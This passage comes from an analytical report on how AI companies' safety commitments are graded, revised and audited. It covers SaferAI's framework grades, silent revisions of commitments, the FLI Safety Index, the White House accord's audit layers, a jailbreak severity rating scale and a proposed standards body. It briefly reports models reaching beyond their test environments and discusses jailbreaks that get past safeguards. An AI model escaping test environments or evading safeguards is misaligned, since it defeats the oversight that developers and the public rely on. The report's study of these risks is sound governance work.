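The increase also had several possible causes. Amazon, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI had published outlines of their safety policies in October 2023 at the request of Britain's technology secretary, according to the UK Government's *Leading frontier AI companies publish safety policies*. After the Seoul summit, the EU and California made frameworks part of their rules. A company that published its first framework in 2025 may have been keeping its promise, preparing for regulation, or both.

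Publishing a framework is also an easy standard to meet if the framework commits the company to very little. Stelling, Murray and colleagues graded the contents of all twelve frameworks in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025). The grades come from SaferAI, a non-profit that specialises in AI risk management, which first released them in December 2025 and later revised them.

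The graders used 65 weighted criteria, which they adapted from practice in industries such as aviation, nuclear power and finance. The criteria include whether the framework states the greatest risk the company will accept, as a probability and a severity, whether it names an executive responsible for risk, and whether it gives internal auditors a role. For each company and criterion, the graders published a score, the passages supporting it and a suggestion for improvement.

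Anthropic scored highest, with 34%, and Cohere lowest, with 8%. The median was 18%. Stelling and colleagues calculated that a company that matched the best score any of the twelve had achieved on each criterion would score 54%, three times the median.

| Part of risk management | Median score | Score from combining the best practices |
|---|---|---|
| Governance | 20% | 75% |
| Treatment of risks | 21% | 54% |
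| Identification of risks | 16% | 47% |
| Analysis and evaluation | 17% | 39% |

The gap is largest in governance, where companies can copy arrangements that have existed elsewhere for decades. The median score for naming a risk officer was zero, and seven of the twelve companies scored zero on internal audit. Copying would help less with risk analysis, where even the best practices combined reach only 39%. Nobody in the industry yet has a good written answer to questions such as how much risk is acceptable, on which all twelve companies scored below 25%.

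Stelling and colleagues concede that a young industry might reasonably score badly against nuclear power. They also set their own criteria, which follow an earlier proposal by Siméon Campos, one of the graders, and others. Another expert might choose different criteria or weight them differently. The comparison with nuclear power is less of a problem for the 54% figure, which shows what companies had already been willing to write. But the graders checked whether commitments were present, not how good they were, and they warn that a written commitment may not reflect actual practice.

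Their most useful finding for holding a company to its framework is that most companies used phrases such as "may consider" or "as appropriate" about major decisions, including whether to pause development. A company can hardly break a promise to consider something. SB 53's penalties give large developers a reason to keep such wording, whereas a public grade rewards precise promises.

### Changes that companies did not announce

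A company can also comply with its safety framework by changing what the framework requires. In *Silent Revision* (September 2026), Zhu examined how often companies change their safety commitments without telling readers.

Zhu, a researcher at the Oxford Internet Institute, collected the public versions of all twelve companies' frameworks and anything the companies had published about revising them. Seven companies had at least two versions to compare. For each pair of versions he examined, he looked for the older version's commitments in the newer one and classed each as unchanged, stronger, weaker, removed or moved to another document. He counted a change as material if it affected, for example, who had to act, what would trigger the action or what would follow from it. He then checked whether someone who read only the company's account of the revision would learn that that specific commitment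 had changed, and in which direction.

Eight of the revisions came with an account, and they contained 392 material changes:

- The company clearly identified 140 of them (36%).
- For 134 (34%), it mentioned the general kind of commitment but not what had happened to it.
- It did not identify the other 118 (30%) at all.

The rate of silent revision is 30% if a vague mention counts as disclosure and 64% if it doesn't. Both figures exclude xAI, which published no account of its four revisions.

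Google DeepMind's threshold for AI that speeds up AI research, for example, used to be "substantially accelerating (e.g. 2x) from 2020–2024 rates". The company removed the number and the dates, leaving only "from historical rates", while announcing that it had "sharpened" its capability levels. An assessor could have tried to measure whether progress was twice as fast as in 2020–2024, but would struggle to decide what counts as substantial acceleration from an unspecified past. OpenAI had committed to "continue to enable external research and government access". In the next version, it replaced this with a discretionary clause on third-party evaluation, and none of the twelve items in its list of changes mentioned this.

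Across all the revisions, including xAI's, 75% of the changes to existing commitments weakened, removed or relocated them. The revisions also added 173 new commitments. If these additions are counted as changes, the share that weakened, removed or relocated a commitment falls to a little under half.

Companies were also less open about weakening their commitments than about strengthening them. On the stricter reading, they failed to identify 70% of weakenings and 52% of strengthenings. Zhu does not infer that they meant to hide anything, and suggests that the people who write the announcements may be keener to describe what is new. A weaker commitment is not always worse, since a company might drop a test after learning that it was useless, but readers can't judge the reason for a change they don't know about.

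The main weakness is how the documents were coded. Claude, a language model, did the first pass, and other runs and versions of Claude checked it. Zhu wrote the rules and settled disagreements, but no other person coded the documents independently. Claude's maker, Anthropic, is also one of the companies in the sample. The models' codings agreed well on which changes were material, but less well on whether a company had announced a change fully or only in part. The range of 30% to 64% is therefore more reliable than either figure alone. Nobody has made the same measurement for safety rules in another industry, so it is hard to say whether the rate is unusually high.

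A simple remedy is to publish a redline, a copy of the document with every change marked, as Anthropic does for most revisions of its main safety policy. A redline lets readers find each change, although it does not explain which ones matter. Anthropic did not publish one for its largest revision, the 2026 rewrite, in which Zhu found 86 material changes.

### The AI Safety Index and the companies' replies

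The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on the dangers of advanced AI, grades companies about twice a year. Its latest grades, from July 2026, cover nine companies and 37 indicators in six areas, such as risk assessment, current harms and governance. The institute gathered public evidence up to 3 June and sent each company a 35-question survey. Seven outside experts then graded the companies in the areas they knew, without fixed weights for the indicators, and the institute averaged their grades.

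| Company | Overall grade (score out of 4.3) | Grade in winter 2025 | Grade for safety framework |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | C+ (2.66) | C+ | B- |
| OpenAI | C (2.28) | C+ | C+ |
| Google DeepMind | C (2.01) | C | C |
| Meta | D+ (1.32) | D | C- |
| Z.ai | D- (0.88) | D | D- |
| Alibaba Cloud | D- (0.87) | D- | D- |
| xAI | F (0.65) | D | D |
| DeepSeek | F (0.47) | D | F |
| Mistral | F (0.33) | Not graded | F |

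Of the eight companies with a previous grade, one improved, four fell and three stayed the same. We should be cautious about the falls because the institute had added a reviewer and two new indicators, on safety incidents and military work, which may explain part of the change. OpenAI's fall is also tiny, since its score is just below the 2.3 that represents a C+.

The index does cover some conduct, including how models performed on outside safety tests, how companies responded to harmful incidents and how they treated whistleblowers. The reviewers also learned from OpenAI's disclosure that outsiders had finished testing a model only after "some period of broad internal use". Someone who had read only OpenAI's framework might have assumed that the tests came first. Even so, the Future of Life Institute says that it cannot verify companies' claims and has to assume that official reports are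 truthful. Companies can also earn credit for signing commitments and answering the institute's survey, which show cooperation more than safety.

Its grades for safety frameworks use SaferAI's indicators and draw on SaferAI's evidence, though the institute's experts did their own scoring. Anthropic's first place in both exercises is therefore weaker confirmation than it looks.

The reviewers concluded that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or abandoned promises to pause on their own if their models approached certain danger thresholds. This is the clearest sign in these studies that voluntary commitments may not last once they become expensive. Because the companies changed the promises first, it isn't quite evidence that they broke them.

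The panel may also be stricter than most. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) notes that several of its members share strong concerns about advanced AI. Mistral had a different objection, telling Axios that the index penalises companies that release their models' weights, since its customers can "build in the specific safety controls their context requires". It gave the news agency AFP a similar answer, according to NDTV's *Global AI Firms Lag On Safety Measures, Report Warns*.

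Mistral's argument is reasonable for some indicators, because a developer has less control over a model that customers run themselves. But releasing a model's weights does not prevent a company from publishing a safety framework or a whistleblowing policy, and Mistral had neither. The three Chinese companies in the index also release open models, and all three scored higher than Mistral.

Max Tegmark, who chairs the institute, told Axios that the survey is "already having an impact in internal discussions" at the companies. As evidence, he said that more than half of them now take part, after showing little interest at first. Five of the nine did answer this time, but xAI failed to reply for the first time since the first edition. Answering a survey is also much easier for a company than delaying a release. Tegmark may well know about discussions outsiders cannot see, but he has an obvious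 interest in the index being influential.

### How to measure the effect of a promise

None of these studies compares what companies did with what they would have done without the commitment. A company that red-teamed its models before it signed and carried on afterwards kept its promise without changing what it did. A company that scores badly may still have improved a great deal because it signed. Wang and colleagues suggest that signatories should report after six months on what they did and whether they acted differently because of the commitment. This would help, although each company would be judging its own motives.

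A better method is to compare changes. Suppose that before a commitment to fix flaws quickly, the companies that later signed it fixed 40% of serious flaws within a month, and that a year afterwards they fixed 60%. Over the same period, similar companies that had not signed improved from 35% to 50%. The signatories gained 20 percentage points, but the others gained 15 without any promise, so the commitment probably accounts for about five. (These figures are invented.)

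For this to work, outsiders must be able to measure the outcome the same way at every company, including those that publish nothing. Researchers could report similar flaws to each company and time the responses. They could also send the same harmful requests to models a company released before and after it signed, if the older models are still available. AI researchers have nothing like the emissions reports that King and Lenox used, so they would have to collect most of the data themselves.

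Companies joined the White House commitments on three different dates, which could help researchers test whether signing changed their behaviour, but the analysis would be difficult. The first group to sign averaged 69% on Wang and colleagues' rubric and the second about 45%, but the leading developers may well have been more careful before they were asked to commit to anything. There are also few comparable companies that never signed, and with only 16 signatories, a single scandal could change the result.

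An experiment could avoid some of these problems by comparing criteria instead of companies. SaferAI scores twelve companies on 65 criteria, which makes 780 scores. It could publish a randomly chosen half of them and hold back the rest for a year. If companies then improved more on the published half, publication would be the likely reason. The researchers would have to measure what companies did as well as what they wrote in their frameworks, or they would learn only whether publishing scores improves the frameworks. They would also miss any improvement that spread from published criteria to unpublished ones. Companies might dislike taking part, but they would lose little from it.

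### Documents and behaviour

Published standards have probably changed what companies write in their safety frameworks. The number of frameworks rose after the Seoul promise, and SaferAI's graders can tell each company which passages its framework lacks. Companies could plausibly make this kind of change to protect their reputations, because a policy team can add a paragraph without delaying a product.

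Even the effect on documents may not last. Zhu notes that an older scorecard, the Foundation Model Transparency Index, found that developers' transparency improved at first and then declined. Of Zhu's eight revisions with an account, three came before California's law took effect in January 2026 and five came after. The law requires a justification for material changes, yet the rate of silent changes was 60% before and 67% after, on the stricter reading. Eight revisions are too few to judge the law, but there is no sign yet that it made companies more forthcoming.

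Some signs suggest that the commitments have changed companies' behaviour. OpenAI and Anthropic both signed agreements that gave the US AI Safety Institute direct access to their models, which is a real concession and close to what they had promised the White House. But no one has shown that they would have refused access without the promise. On the most demanding question, whether to stop when a model becomes dangerous, four leading companies have loosened their commitments while researchers were publicly grading them.

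A benchmark might also work by helping other people put pressure on companies. Wang and colleagues cite research on the Corporate Accountability Index, which has scored technology and telecommunications companies on users' rights since 2015. The researcher interviewed representatives of 11 companies and 14 civil society groups, and concluded that the index had given campaigners clear, newsworthy information to use. The AI scorecards could provide similar information to customers, insurers and regulators, who can penalise companies in ways that a bad grade alone does not.

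So far, published benchmarks appear to change what companies write in their documents, but whether they also change behaviour is unproven. A guide's publisher should therefore not count a mention in a company's framework as evidence that anyone there works differently.

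## Can anyone check whether a company meets the guide?

Researchers who graded AI companies from outside had to rely mostly on what the companies published. An external audit, in which an independent party assesses whether a company meets stated criteria, could reveal more because the company can show the auditor records that it would never publish. But much of the advice in the existing guides gives an auditor no criterion that a company could clearly fail.

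### What an auditor needs

An audit can establish very little about whether a company meets the guide unless five things are in place. The Partnership on AI advises giving external evaluators enough access, computing resources and time, and this advice shows why each of the five matters.

1. A criterion that says what the company must do. "Enough time" leaves the auditor to decide whether a week is enough.
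2. Evidence that the company must produce, such as a log of when the evaluators could use the model. If nothing obliges the company to keep records, it can truthfully say that it has none.
3. A pass mark. If four out of five evaluators got access in time, somebody has to decide whether the company has passed.
4. Access to documents, staff and sometimes the model itself.
5. Independence, so that the auditor can report a failure without fear of losing the client.

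A guide's publisher can write the criteria, list the evidence and set the pass marks, but an auditor's access and independence depend mostly on its contract with the company.

### Rewriting one guideline

The Partnership on AI asks developers of frontier models to "scan for novel or emerging risks" by running experiments to find dangerous capabilities and possible misuse. Suppose a developer called Cedar has a new model nearly ready. In March its staff spend two weeks testing whether the model helps with biological weapons or cyberattacks, using the same tests they ran on its predecessor. They find nothing alarming and write a short memo. In April Cedar trains the model further to improve its coding, and in May it releases the updated model.

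One auditor decides that Cedar has met the guideline because it ran experiments that looked for dangerous capabilities and misuse, and documented them in a memo. A second auditor decides that Cedar has failed. She argues that old tests look for old risks, so Cedar never scanned for novel ones, and that in any case it released a different model from the one it tested. The auditors agree on all the facts but disagree about what "scan" and "novel" mean, and the guideline gives them no way to resolve this.

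The following version would lead both of them to the same answer. The numbers are invented.

1. The developer tests the exact version that it will release, within the 30 days before release. If it trains the model any further, it tests again.
2. The tests cover biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks, and the model getting into systems it was not meant to use. They also cover one kind of risk that the developer has never tested for, which someone outside the model's development team chooses.
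3. Testers spend at least 200 hours on the work, and people who did not build the model do at least half of it.
4. The developer keeps a dated log of every test and result. Before release, a named executive signs a written decision on each unexpected finding.
5. A developer that misses any of these requirements fails.

Cedar fails because it tested too early, changed the model afterwards and did not look for any new kind of risk. An auditor with little expertise in AI could establish most of this from the log and the release date. Auditors might still disagree about whether a risk is of a new kind, but that dispute is much narrower than the original one.

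A company can meet even this precise requirement without testing its model thoroughly. A team can fill the 200 hours with easy tests, and whoever chooses the new risk can pick one that the model is sure to handle well. The requirement measures effort because effort is easy to count. A company whose tester found a serious new danger in eight hours would still need another 192 hours of testing to pass, even if those hours found nothing more.

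The requirement would also go out of date quickly. Someone drafting the list of risks in 2023 might easily have left out models getting into outside systems during their own safety tests. Infosecurity Magazine reports that Anthropic, Meta and OpenAI have all since disclosed incidents in which models reached beyond their test environments. The 200 hours would be a poor measure once AI agents did most of the testing. A publisher could keep the basic duty fixed and revise the details every six months, but developers would then have to prepare for a test that might change before their model was ready.

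The Partnership's vague wording lets the same sentence apply to risks nobody has thought of yet. But an auditor can't use that wording alone. If the Partnership wants outsiders to judge companies by its guidance, someone has to write a more exact version and keep it up to date.

### The White House Accord on Super Intelligence

Six large AI companies have promised to hire outside auditors but have not settled what the auditors will check. They made this promise in the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which President Trump and the companies' executives signed on 29 September 2026. The title reflects an executive order of the same day directing federal agencies to say "super intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence".

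The signatories were Sundar Pichai for Google, Dario Amodei for Anthropic, Mark Zuckerberg for Meta, Greg Brockman for OpenAI, Elon Musk for xAI and Jensen Huang for the chipmaker Nvidia. Amazon and Microsoft, which belong to the Frontier Model Forum, did not sign. The text is one page long, followed by a page of signatures.

According to the National Law Review, the accord says that every company developing and deploying frontier models should have four layers of controls and audits:

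1. Internal controls that monitor a model's capabilities and alignment (roughly, whether it behaves as its developer intends) during training and deployment. The accord names cybersecurity, biosecurity, chemical threats and models that hack or enter technical systems in unintended ways.
2. An internal team that checks whether the controls work as intended and whether the company fixes the problems they reveal.
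3. An independent external auditor or evaluator that assesses whether the controls, monitoring and detection work as intended.
4. An independent committee of the board of directors that receives the reports of the internal and external auditors and makes sure the company deals with what they find.

The companies also agreed to meet regularly to develop standards and best practices. The accord adds that "it may make sense to codify these steps into laws or regulations" over time, but gives no date.

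The accord sets no criteria for the audits and names no auditors. It doesn't specify what qualifies someone as an auditor, what makes an auditor independent or how auditors should carry out tests. It imposes no penalties, puts no federal agency in charge of compliance and doesn't require companies to publish the results. It also doesn't specify what the board committee must do if an auditor reports a serious problem. Trump called the accord "morally binding", but it has no legal force, according to Eastland in *Trump backs independent AI audits in shift toward stronger safety measures*.

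Under the four layers, each company polices itself with the help of an auditor it chooses, although Trump told reporters that the companies are "really going to be policing each other" (Scribner, Mills and Curi, 2026, *Trump, top AI leaders agree to voluntary "accord" on AI standards*). The accord has no equivalent of the American nuclear industry's peer inspections, in which the operators' institute sends experienced staff from other operators to inspect a plant.

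### The case for the accord's model

The best argument for the accord's structure is that it is familiar from other industries. Banks, manufacturers and healthcare companies already have managers who run controls, staff who check them, outsiders who check them again and a board that hears the results. The National Law Review explains the principle that management shouldn't be the only party deciding whether its own controls work.

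It also gives two reasons why the model might suit AI. First, developers know things about their systems that regulators do not, so it makes sense for companies to show that their controls work rather than for the government to specify each control. Second, a general duty to have effective controls and independent testing may last longer than a rule about how to build a model. The 30-day rule I invented is the kind of detail that would need constant amendment if a legislature enacted it.

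Having the auditor report to the board committee could matter too. A company may stand to earn a great deal from releasing a model quickly, even when its tests have left some risks unresolved. If the auditor's report goes only to the executives in charge of the release, they can talk themselves into accepting those risks. They would find it harder to suppress a report that goes to independent directors.

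### An audit without agreed criteria

The opposing argument is that such an audit proves little. Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, an opinion article in Fortune, points out that two developers could keep the same promise with audits of "vastly different levels of rigor and objectivity". She describes an evaluator that agrees to a narrow scope, runs its tests and issues a favourable report. Customers may take the report as an endorsement of the whole system, though it didn't cover the most serious risks. The evaluator may also have helped design the controls it is judging.

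Desai runs Schellman, a firm that sells accredited assessments of AI systems. Her proposed remedies include minimum qualifications for assessors, independent reviews of their work and, where appropriate, accreditation. All of these would favour established firms like hers, which is a reason to be careful about them. Her account of the gaps is more credible, because the National Law Review lists most of the same ones even though its view of the accord is much more favourable.

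The accord's wording makes the problem worse because it asks auditors whether controls are working "as intended", which lets each company set its own pass mark. Suppose one developer designs a filter to stop 99% of dangerous requests and another designs one to stop 80%. If both filters work as intended, both companies pass, even though the second may let through 20 times as many dangerous requests. The audits could still catch a broken filter, but customers couldn't use them to judge which company was safer.

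The deadline for hiring auditors also comes before the deadline for setting standards. On 3 December the White House said that the signatories would form their internal teams and hire external auditors by 31 December 2026, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday*. They have until 31 January 2027 to put minimum internal standards for their controls in place, so the auditors may start work a month before there is a minimum to audit against. Each company will also aim to have its board committee meet by 31 January to review compliance, which could be the same day it puts the standards in place.

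No signatory appears to have named an auditor or announced the start of an audit under the accord by early December 2026. A company could have begun one without saying so, since the accord does not require disclosure. Several signatories, including Anthropic and OpenAI, had already promised to use independent evaluators, so some outside testing would probably have happened without the accord.

This gap gives the guides a chance to gain recognition. An auditor who starts work in January will need criteria, and could reasonably begin with the Berkeley profile's nine minimum steps or the British advice on testable thresholds. If several auditors took their criteria from the same guide, it would gain the third sign of recognition, assessment against its text, without any action by a legislature. So far there is no evidence that any auditor plans to do this.

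A government can also make checking difficult by keeping its criteria secret. In June 2026 Trump ordered a voluntary regime under which the government would scrutinise frontier models before their release, according to Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026). In August, Nolan's *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private* (2026) reported that outsiders could not read the rules. Secrecy may be sensible for a test that reveals how to misuse a model, but if customers can't see the criteria, they can't tell what standard a company met when it says it passed.

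### Auditors inside the company

The second layer of the accord resembles internal audit, which researchers have studied for longer. In *Closing the AI Accountability Gap* (2020), Inioluwa Deborah Raji, Andrew Smart and colleagues, several of them at Google and one at the Partnership on AI, proposed a procedure for auditing an AI system while a company is still building it. The auditors first decide what to examine and identify who is involved. They then collect the documents the development team should have produced, test the system, and weigh the results before release. They count a missing document as a finding, which helps when a company keeps no records.

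Internal auditors can see unreleased models and early design decisions, which outsiders seldom can. But they depend on the company for their salaries and promotions. Jonas Schuett argues in *Frontier AI developers need an internal audit function* (2024) that they should therefore report directly to the board and be independent of senior management. He expects them to find weak risk management, give directors a more accurate picture of the danger and give whistleblowers someone to approach. He also warns that management can capture them and that they add friction to a company's work.

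Both works mainly set out how internal audit should operate. They do not measure whether AI companies that have it cause less harm, and hardly anyone could measure this yet, because the practice is still rare in companies' written policies, as SaferAI's grades showed. The accord could change this, and it gives the board committee the reports that Schuett thinks directors need. Each company chooses whether to make its internal teams independent of the executives who decide on releases.

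External auditors face a different shortage, that of combined expertise. Desai notes that technical evaluators understand how models behave and how people attack them, while assurance firms know how to examine controls and evidence, and having one skill doesn't guarantee having the other. Politics may further reduce the number of acceptable auditors. Eastland reports that Trump administration officials distrusted the groups best suited to reviewing frontier models because of their ties to effective altruism, a movement that tries to calculate how to do the most good and whose supporters generally favour slowing AI development. The government might therefore not consider an evaluator independent even if it is financially independent of every AI company.

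### A scale for rating jailbreaks

In November 2026 the Frontier Model Forum published a draft that is much closer to an auditable criterion, version 1.0 of its Jailbreak Rating Framework. A jailbreak is a way of prompting a model that gets past its safeguards. The framework rates how serious a jailbreak is when it makes a model more useful for cyberattacks, and it resembles CVSS, the scoring system that security teams use for software flaws. The Forum is taking comments until 21 December and advises against relying on the framework before then, as Tom's Hardware's *New framework grades AI jailbreaks across capability gains* explains.

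The framework has four components, each scored from zero to three. Two measure severity (how much a jailbreak helps an attacker, and on how many kinds of task) and two measure likelihood (how easy the jailbreak is to use and to find). The last column of this table shows the scores for an invented jailbreak.

| Component | Zero means | Three means | Invented score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capability gain | No improvement on existing models or tools | Help similar to that of a model without safeguards | 2 |
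| Capability scope | Works for one specific action or target | Works across at least two unrelated kinds of attack without redesign | 1 |
| Ease of deployment | Needs an expert to steer it | A novice can use it with little effort | 3 |
| Ease of discovery | Needs great expense, special access or special infrastructure | Anyone can look it up | 1 |

The invented jailbreak scores 3 out of 6 for severity and 4 out of 6 for likelihood, for a total of 7 out of 12. The Forum turns the total into a rating between low and critical. The total may not decide the rating by itself, because the Forum treats capability gain as the most important component and uses it to limit the effect of the others. For example, being easy to find does not make a jailbreak serious if it gives an attacker no new capability.

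Two assessors could still disagree. If one scores the capability gain as 1 and the other as 2, their totals are 6 and 7, which might fall under different ratings. But they can see exactly where they differ and, unlike Cedar's two auditors, can settle it by comparing the jailbroken model with the tools already available.

A shared scale would also help the people who report jailbreaks. Developers currently grade these reports themselves, using what AI Frontiers' *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here's How to Fix It* calls "opaque rubrics". With a public scale, a researcher who thought a developer had played down a report could rate it themselves and challenge the developer's rating.

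However, a jailbreak's rating can change over time, because the capability gain depends on what else attackers can use. Anthropic proposed a very similar scale in July 2026 and illustrated this with a software flaw from December 2021. A jailbreak that made a model find the flaw that month, before other tools could, would have been serious, but it would score zero today because every scanner detects the flaw. The rating makes sense as a measure of present danger but is a poor record of a company's conduct. If a developer left a jailbreak unfixed, the jailbreak's rating could fall as competitors' models caught up, so an assessor would need the rating from the day the developer learned of the problem.

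Anthropic's version also adds up four scores. Assessors can raise the resulting level if they think it understates the danger, but they can never lower it. This is a sensible guard against developers excusing themselves, and it would be worth having in any scale that companies apply to their own products.

Even a perfectly accurate rating describes only the jailbreak, not the conduct of the company that made the model. To judge conduct, a guide would have to add a rule, such as a 14-day deadline for developers to fix any jailbreak rated "high". An auditor could then compare dates to check whether a developer met the deadline. The Forum's draft would supply an agreed meaning of "high", which is the hardest part of that rule.

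### What a certificate covers

Companies can already buy AI assessments from established certifiers. On 14 October 2026 the British Standards Institution (BSI), Britain's national standards body, launched three schemes, according to Biometric Update's *BSI launches AI assurance schemes spanning biometrics, LLMs and risk management*.

The first covers biometric systems that the EU's AI Act classes as high-risk, such as remote identification and emotion recognition. BSI reviews the technical documents, the provider's quality management and, where relevant, the model and its data. The scheme is a pilot because BSI does not yet have the official designation it needs to issue the certification, so for now it can only help companies prepare.

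The second tests finished applications built on language models, such as chatbots and summarising tools. BSI can measure whether the answers are correct, consistent with the facts, relevant and free of toxic language. It tests the whole application, including the client's own data and safeguards, which is useful to a business about to offer its customers a chatbot. None of these measures would show whether the underlying model could help someone make a biological weapon.

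The third is the most relevant to best-practice guides. BSI assesses how well a company manages the risks of a particular AI product, using NIST's AI Risk Management Framework and an international standard, ISO/IEC 23894. A company that passes receives a certificate that names both documents, a technical report and the right to display BSI's mark. NIST's framework is voluntary and has no pass mark, but BSI now judges products against it and can refuse a certificate. This is the third sign of recognition, and it came about because BSI was willing to decide what counts as a pass.

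None of the three schemes uses the Partnership's guidance or the Forum's reports. The reason may be commercial, since BSI's customers include many firms that build products with AI, while only a few companies train frontier models.

BSI cites a survey in which 67% of business leaders said they would trust AI tools more if an external organisation had validated them. BSI sells such validation, and the survey measured trust rather than safety. Compulsory certification brought no discernible improvement to Responsible Care, and certifying AI companies' risk management could also fail to improve it.

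Repeated testing might help. Desai describes a new service that combines SOC 2, an established type of report on a company's security controls, with certification against AIUC-1, the insurance start-up's standard for AI agents. The service retests the agents every quarter. This addresses one of the problems in the Cedar example, because a system that a developer changed after passing would be tested again.

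### Are the tests good enough?

A more basic objection is that nobody can test AI safety well enough to base a benchmark of practice on the results. David Sacks, Trump's former chief AI adviser, attended the lunch at which the accord was signed. According to Eastland, he has dismissed outside assessments as "pseudoscience". That word is too strong, but people who make the tests admit to serious problems with them.

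In 2025, MLCommons, an industry consortium, published an early version of a test that measures how well models resist jailbreaks. It recommended the test to auditors, among others, but warned that the error rates of its automated graders were "not yet suitable for high-stakes decisions". The test also covered only single exchanges in English, although a real attacker can keep trying over a long conversation. MLCommons planned further versions, which may remove these limits.

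Grading errors matter most when failures are rare. Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, a public record of outside tests, put the chance that a single attempt would break the chemical-weapons safeguards of OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra at 1.4% in November 2026. Suppose that another tester used a grader that caught every real failure but also wrongly flagged 5% of harmless answers. A model with a true failure rate of 1.4% would then appear to fail about 6.3% of the time (1.4% plus 5% of the remaining 98.6%). If a guide set the pass mark at 5%, the model would fail because of the grader. (The grader and the pass mark are invented, and this is not an estimate of Gray Swan's own errors.)

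Gray Swan keeps its test questions private so that developers do not train their models on them. This helps keep the tests valid, but a company that disputes its score, or a court that has to rely on it, cannot examine the questions itself. A trusted third party would have to check them.

These are good reasons for a guide not to use a test score as its pass mark yet, but much weaker reasons not to audit companies at all. The rewritten requirement for Cedar doesn't depend on a score. Even if the tests are crude, an auditor can check that a developer tested the right version, kept the results and had a named person decide what to do about them. An auditor can also check whether the developer told that person how often the tests go wrong.

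Companies may treat a good audit of their procedures as proof that their models are safe. A developer could follow every step, use a test that misses the danger and release a harmful model with a clean report. The audit report should therefore state what the tests could not detect, much as Desai wants assessors to state what they left out. For the next few years, an honest auditor will probably be able to judge only how careful a company was, not whether its conclusions about safety were correct.

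## Who has the authority to write the guide?

An auditor needs criteria to judge an AI company, and someone has to write them. A government can give the author legal power to set rules. Without that power, the author needs the trust of developers, governments and the public, and these groups tend to trust different people.

### Four kinds of author

AI guides and standards have come from industry consortia, government institutes, formal standards bodies, and non-profits that bring several interest groups together.

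| Author | Expertise | Speed | Independence | Acceptance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Industry consortium (Frontier Model Forum) | Knows its members' own methods | Five technical reports in under a year | Members pay for it and fill its board | Probably strong among members, weaker outside |
| Multistakeholder non-profit (Partnership on AI) | Broad, but thin on test methods | Draft in 2023, expanded in 2024 | Companies and non-profits have equal numbers of directors, but companies also donate | Many participants, who do not necessarily endorse the text |
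| Government institute (NIST) | Technical staff, who need companies' cooperation to test unreleased models | Two drafts of AI 800-1 by early 2025, with no final version on record | Independent of companies, exposed to politics | Public standing at home, less certain abroad |
| Formal standards body (ETSI) | Depends on whom its members send | From eight months to several years | Formal rules and votes, though large firms can afford more delegates | The best claim to speak for a whole field |

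The Frontier Model Forum can ask its members how they ran a test and what went wrong, which outsiders often cannot do. But a body funded by its members' fees is unlikely to publish a norm that several of them would fail.

A government institute doesn't have this problem, but its priorities can change with an election. In 2025 the Trump administration renamed the US AI Safety Institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). Under Australia's plan, as Piper Alderman explains it, a new regulator would enforce the rules and the country's AI Safety Institute would supply technical expertise. The institute could then advise on what the rules should require without having to punish the companies whose cooperation it needs.

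Formal standards bodies work faster when people already agree. ETSI, which had started from a finished British code, turned its AI security specification into a European standard in eight months. The European Commission asked two other bodies, CEN and CENELEC, to write standards for the AI Act by April 2025, and they missed the deadline.

A consortium is therefore the obvious choice to write a manual for tests that will run next month. Regulators and courts have more reason to rely on a guide from a standards body, but they may have to wait years for one.

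### How the Partnership on AI drafted its guidance

The Partnership on AI sought wide acceptance by involving more than 40 institutions, including AI companies, universities and civil society organisations, and then inviting the public to comment on the 2023 text before revising it.

The comments mainly changed whom the guide addresses. After a 2024 workshop on open models with GitHub, a Microsoft subsidiary that hosts software, the Partnership gave tasks to companies that adapt models, host them or build applications on them, as well as to the original developers.

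This was a substantial change, and it makes sense on its merits. It also suited the largest developers because it moved some responsibility to other companies, so it is hard to tell from the outcome whether the public persuaded the developers or told them what they wanted to hear.

The revision did not add thresholds. Companies and their critics can endorse "comprehensive cybersecurity standards" while disagreeing about what those are, but agreeing on a numerical threshold would require one side to give way. A drafting process that depends on broad agreement will probably keep producing texts that auditors find hard to apply.

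The participation of 40 institutions also gives the guide less authority than it might seem to, because the Partnership warns readers not to treat the text as its contributors' view. The list of contributors shows only whom the Partnership consulted. By contrast, the national standards organisations that voted for ETSI's AI security standard approved a specific text.

Two simple changes would help. The Partnership could publish a reply to each significant comment, as American federal agencies must when they make binding rules. It could also ask every contributing company to state publicly whether it will follow the finished guide. Some would decline, but outsiders would learn something from that too.

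### The standards authority that three developers plan

In July 2026 Demis Hassabis, the co-founder of Google DeepMind, proposed a new American organisation to test leading AI models before release. He based the idea on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), the private body that regulates American securities brokers. According to The Straits Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body* (2026), he expected industry to provide most of the money, because the organisation would need to attract top technical staff and pay for large-scale testing.

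The Information's *Anthropic, OpenAI, Google Quietly Discussed an AI Safety Standards Body* reports that the three companies began talking before 12 September, when Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, publicly called on AI companies to coordinate on testing and auditing. On 15 September OpenAI confirmed that it was working with Anthropic and Google on an idea that grew out of Hassabis's proposal.

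That confirmation is the strongest public evidence for the plan. Most of the detail comes from unnamed people who spoke to one news outlet. On 24 September, The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape* reported that the companies hoped to launch the body by the end of 2026 or early in 2027, without government oversight. Its tentative name is the Standards Authority for Frontier AI, according to *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI* (Stan, 2026) in The Next Web, which had not independently verified the report.

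A more detailed summary of the same reporting comes from 李, in *报道：谷歌、OpenAI和Anthropic推进成立AI安全组织，最早今年年底启动*, an article on a Chinese financial news site. It lists four functions for the new body:

1. Support outside testing of models before release.
2. Set rules for how developers report safety and security incidents.
3. Specify what companies must do in practice to keep the voluntary commitments they have already made.
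4. Set qualifications for independent auditors and certify those who meet them.

If the companies carried out the last two, they would fill two of the largest gaps in the existing guides. Auditors could check something more exact than a promise to test "as appropriate", and customers would have some way to tell whether an auditor was qualified.

The working group has not settled whether the new body should test models itself. CAISI already does some testing, but some members doubt that it has the resources for increasingly complex tests. 李 also names candidates under discussion for leading positions, including Sriram Krishnan, a former AI adviser in the Trump White House, and Arati Prabhakar, who ran the White House science office under President Biden. The organisers had not yet approached everyone on the list.

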